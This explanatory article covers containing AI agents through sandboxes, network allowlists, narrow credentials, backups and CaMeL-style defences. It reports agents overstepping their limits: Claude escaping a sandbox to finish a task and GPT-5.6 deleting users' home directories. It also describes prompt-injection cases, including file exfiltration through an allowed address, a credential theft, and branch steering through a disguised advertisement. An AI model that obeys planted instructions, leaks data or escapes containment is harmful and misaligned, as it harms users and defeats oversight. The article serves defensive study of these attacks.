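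Data can leak even through an approved address. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so its list of allowed addresses included them. An outside researcher showed that a hostile file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The network filter let the upload through because the address was on the list.

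Anthropic concluded that allowing an address means allowing everything an agent can do there, so it added a filter that accepts only requests carrying the session's own credential. The bakery has the same problem with its hosting service. If a filter checks only the address, an attacker who is also a customer of that service could get the agent to upload files to the attacker's site.

Narrow credentials limit what an agent can do at an address it needs. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, the user's real GitHub credential stays outside the sandbox and the agent gets a limited one. A separate program attaches the real credential only after checking that the agent is sending changes only to the permitted branch (a separate line of versions of the project). The bakery's owner could let the agent write to a draft branch and publish from another. Some services offer only keys to the whole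 account, so somebody has to build a filter like Anthropic's or accept the risk.

An internal test at Anthropic in February 2026 shows why a model's judgment can't replace these limits. A researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like a routine request from a colleague. It included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it, and Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 repeats. Because the instruction came from the user, a reviewer that checks whether the user asked for an action would not have blocked it. A sandbox without access to the credentials, or without a route to that address, would have prevented the theft.

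The 25 runs used a single prompt, so they don't measure how often such tricks work in general.

### Backups that the agent can't reach

Backups are the least disruptive restriction because they don't block any work. With hourly backups, the owner loses at most an hour of work to a deletion, and half an hour on average.

The agent must not be able to change the website's backup copies. If it works from the owner's account while the backup disk is connected, one bad command could delete both the website and its backup. The owner should therefore also send each version of the website to another machine, using a credential that can't erase earlier versions.

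Practice restores cost little compared with what they protect. Suppose the bakery's owner spends 15 minutes a month restoring the website to an empty folder and checking that it works. At $60 an hour, that is $180 a year. In the earlier example, a one-in-ten chance that the backup fails raised the expected damage from a wiped disk from $500 to $2,450. At a 0.5% daily chance of a wipe, a working year of 250 days has 1.25 wipes on average, so the unreliable backup would cost

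*1.25 × ($2,450 − $500) ≈ $2,440*

a year. The practice restores are worth it even if they remove only a tenth of that.

### Keeping instructions and data apart

Limits on files and addresses don't stop the caterer's text from influencing how the agent uses the access it has. CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, deals with this by using two models. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works, and the same steps apply to the bakery:

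1. A privileged model reads only the owner's request. It writes a short program that reads the menu, extracts the dishes and prices, fills in the page and publishes it.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the menu and returns the dishes and prices.
3. An interpreter runs the program. It keeps track of which values came from the menu, and checks them against security rules before each tool call.

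If the menu contains an instruction to email the customer orders to a stranger, the agent doesn't send them, because the program has no such step and the model that wrote it never reads the menu. The planted text can still change the data, for example by giving a false price. Rules are meant to catch the dangerous cases, such as Willison's example of an agent that takes an email address from a message, where a rule requires the user's approval unless the address is already trusted. Willison calls CaMeL the first credible defense that doesn't just add more AI, but he worries about users having to write and maintain such rules.

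The main drawback of restricting access is that agents leave work unfinished. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured this on 112 industrial equipment management tasks, which a main agent divided among four specialized agents. One of the researchers had also helped create CaMeL.

| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
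|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% |

Most failures happened because the program was final before the agent saw any data. If the caterer's menu turned out to be a photograph, an ordinary agent could look for a tool that reads text in images, but CaMeL could do so only if the privileged model had planned for it. Better models plan for more of these cases, which probably explains why GPT-5.5 lost so little, although Fable 5 lost more than 20 points.

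Multi-CaMeL fixes a weakness that appears when agents give one another work. In one test, an agent fetched details of job applicants from a database, and the main agent passed a summary to a third agent to send to a colleague. The message also contained an instruction planted in the database. The third agent treated the whole message as an order and emailed the details to an outsider, even though CaMeL protected each agent individually. Multi-CaMeL sends such text separately so that the model that plans the next agent's work can't read it.

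In a second set of tests with 949 attacks per model, an average of 12.9% succeeded without protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. None of the attacks worked on GPT-5.5 even without protection, so multi-CaMeL prevented no attacks on that model, and it cut the share of tasks completed from 86.6% to 66.0%. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt might still succeed against GPT-5.5, so the protection may be more useful than this test can show.

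The number of ordinary tasks that agents fail to complete under restrictions varies widely between comparisons. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested CaMeL's published code on a standard set of office, banking and travel tasks. CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, which lets the agent choose its next step after seeing each result, completed 59 and let a few attacks through.

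The results are worse for agents with a shell, the kind that people run on their own machines. *INFUSE* tested two defenses on such agents, a simplified rule based on CaMeL and a system of programmable permissions called Progent. Neither measurably reduced successful attacks, and Progent cut the rate of completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of the four models. The test didn't include the full CaMeL, so it mainly shows that CaMeL's approach is hard to transfer to a shell. A shell command can do almost anything, so what to check is less obvious than with a tool that sends email, where a defense can check the recipient.

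Operating a screen is harder still, because an agent normally looks at the screen before each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model plan in advance for everything the agent might encounter, such as cookie notices and failed clicks. The plans grew from an average of about 50 lines of code to more than 200, and the agent used 1.88 times as many tokens. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the screen and five attempts at each task, the protected agent achieved 57% of the unprotected agent's performance. It completed 28% of the same tasks on the first attempt.

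An attacker could still choose which of the planned steps the agent took, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it because its plan included closing cookie notices.

### Fewer approvals instead of more finished tasks

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that comparisons like these exaggerate the cost. Earlier tests found that hard protections cut task completion by up to 30%. But in those tests the protected agent had to stop whenever a rule blocked it, while the unprotected agent did whatever it liked, as if a person had approved everything. Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, propose counting approvals too:

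*TCR@k = share of tasks completed with at most k approvals*

Suppose a protected agent finishes 60 of 100 tasks alone and another 25 with one approval each. Its score is 60% with no approvals allowed (*k* = 0) and 85% with up to one allowed per task (*k* = 1). An agent that has to ask before every important action might also reach 85%, but only after hundreds of approvals.

The agent Prudentia receives the security rules in advance and plans around them. It needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than an earlier protected agent, and completed up to 9% more tasks without any approvals. Part of the reduction comes from letting the user approve a document instead of each action that follows from it. If an email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email once instead of all ten actions.

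But if the bakery's owner only skims the caterer's menu before giving that single approval, the agent will treat any instruction hidden in the menu as trusted. Ten approval prompts would at least have shown the owner what the agent was about to do, although few people read ten prompts carefully.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, reduce a different cost. CaMeL normally discovers a forbidden step only when it gets there, after the agent has spent time and money on the earlier ones. CaMeLoT checks the whole program before any tool runs. A rule for the bakery could be

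*A [ not publish U approved ]*,

where *A* means "on every path through the program" and *U* means "until". If some path publishes the page without approval, the checker returns that path and the privileged model rewrites the program. The check simplifies loops, so it can reject a program that is actually safe.

### Limits that companies added after failures

AI companies have mostly tightened access after something went wrong. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let a downloaded project run code in Claude Code before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Claude Code now waits for that agreement before it reads the project's settings, which barely inconveniences users. After GPT-5.6 deleted users' home directories, OpenAI promised to steer more people toward Codex's safer settings.

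Turning off the internet, as Anthropic did for its internal evaluations after incidents such as the false police tip, has greater drawbacks. Testers who want to know how an agent handles real websites now have to build copies, and an agent may behave differently on a copy. Most users don't have this option, since an agent without internet access couldn't do tasks such as publishing the bakery's menu.

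Anthropic also restricts who can use a model. In April 2026 it decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because the model could do too much damage. It expects to release models of similar ability more widely once defenders have secured important systems.

### Hard limits or automated review

Willison and Anthropic disagree about which protection users should rely on. Willison wants to keep harmful tools and data out of an agent's reach, partly because the best models have become very good at getting through firewalls when they treat the source of an instruction as trusted. That ability is a good reason not to rely on an agent's judgment, but it also means sandboxes have to be better. Anthropic reports that Claude has escaped a sandbox to finish a task.

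Anthropic argued against relying on sandboxes when it introduced auto mode. It considers them safe but a lot of work to maintain, because users have to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. Automated review needs much less setup and can take the user's request into account.

The strength of this objection depends on the work. The bakery's website needs the same folder, addresses and credential every month, so the owner configures them only once. Somebody who asks an agent to fix the printer today and sort photos tomorrow would have to give the sandbox new permissions almost every time. A task that needs the network can still be partly isolated. Allowing three addresses leaves far fewer ways to leak data than allowing the whole internet, although the Cowork case shows that one allowed address can be enough for a leak.

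Anthropic's position has moved closer to Willison's. *How we contain Claude across products*, its May 2026 account of containment, says that defenses in the model aren't enough on their own. It reports that on one test, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt but 5% to 6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model. Willison (2026) called the account fantastic because he often can't tell how far to trust a sandbox that its maker hasn't documented.

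The two protections also work well together because they fail in different situations. A sandbox would have stopped the theft of the employee's credentials, which looked like an ordinary request. A reviewer may stop an agent from overwriting good files in a folder that the sandbox lets it change. Anthropic recommends adding isolation when auto mode runs unattended.

The agent could build the bakery's page in a container with three allowed addresses and a credential for drafts. A reviewing model would approve or reject any request for further access, such as downloading from a new address, so the owner wouldn't have to configure every exception in advance. The owner would still have to read the finished page before publishing it, because neither the sandbox nor the reviewing model has the correct cake prices to check it against.
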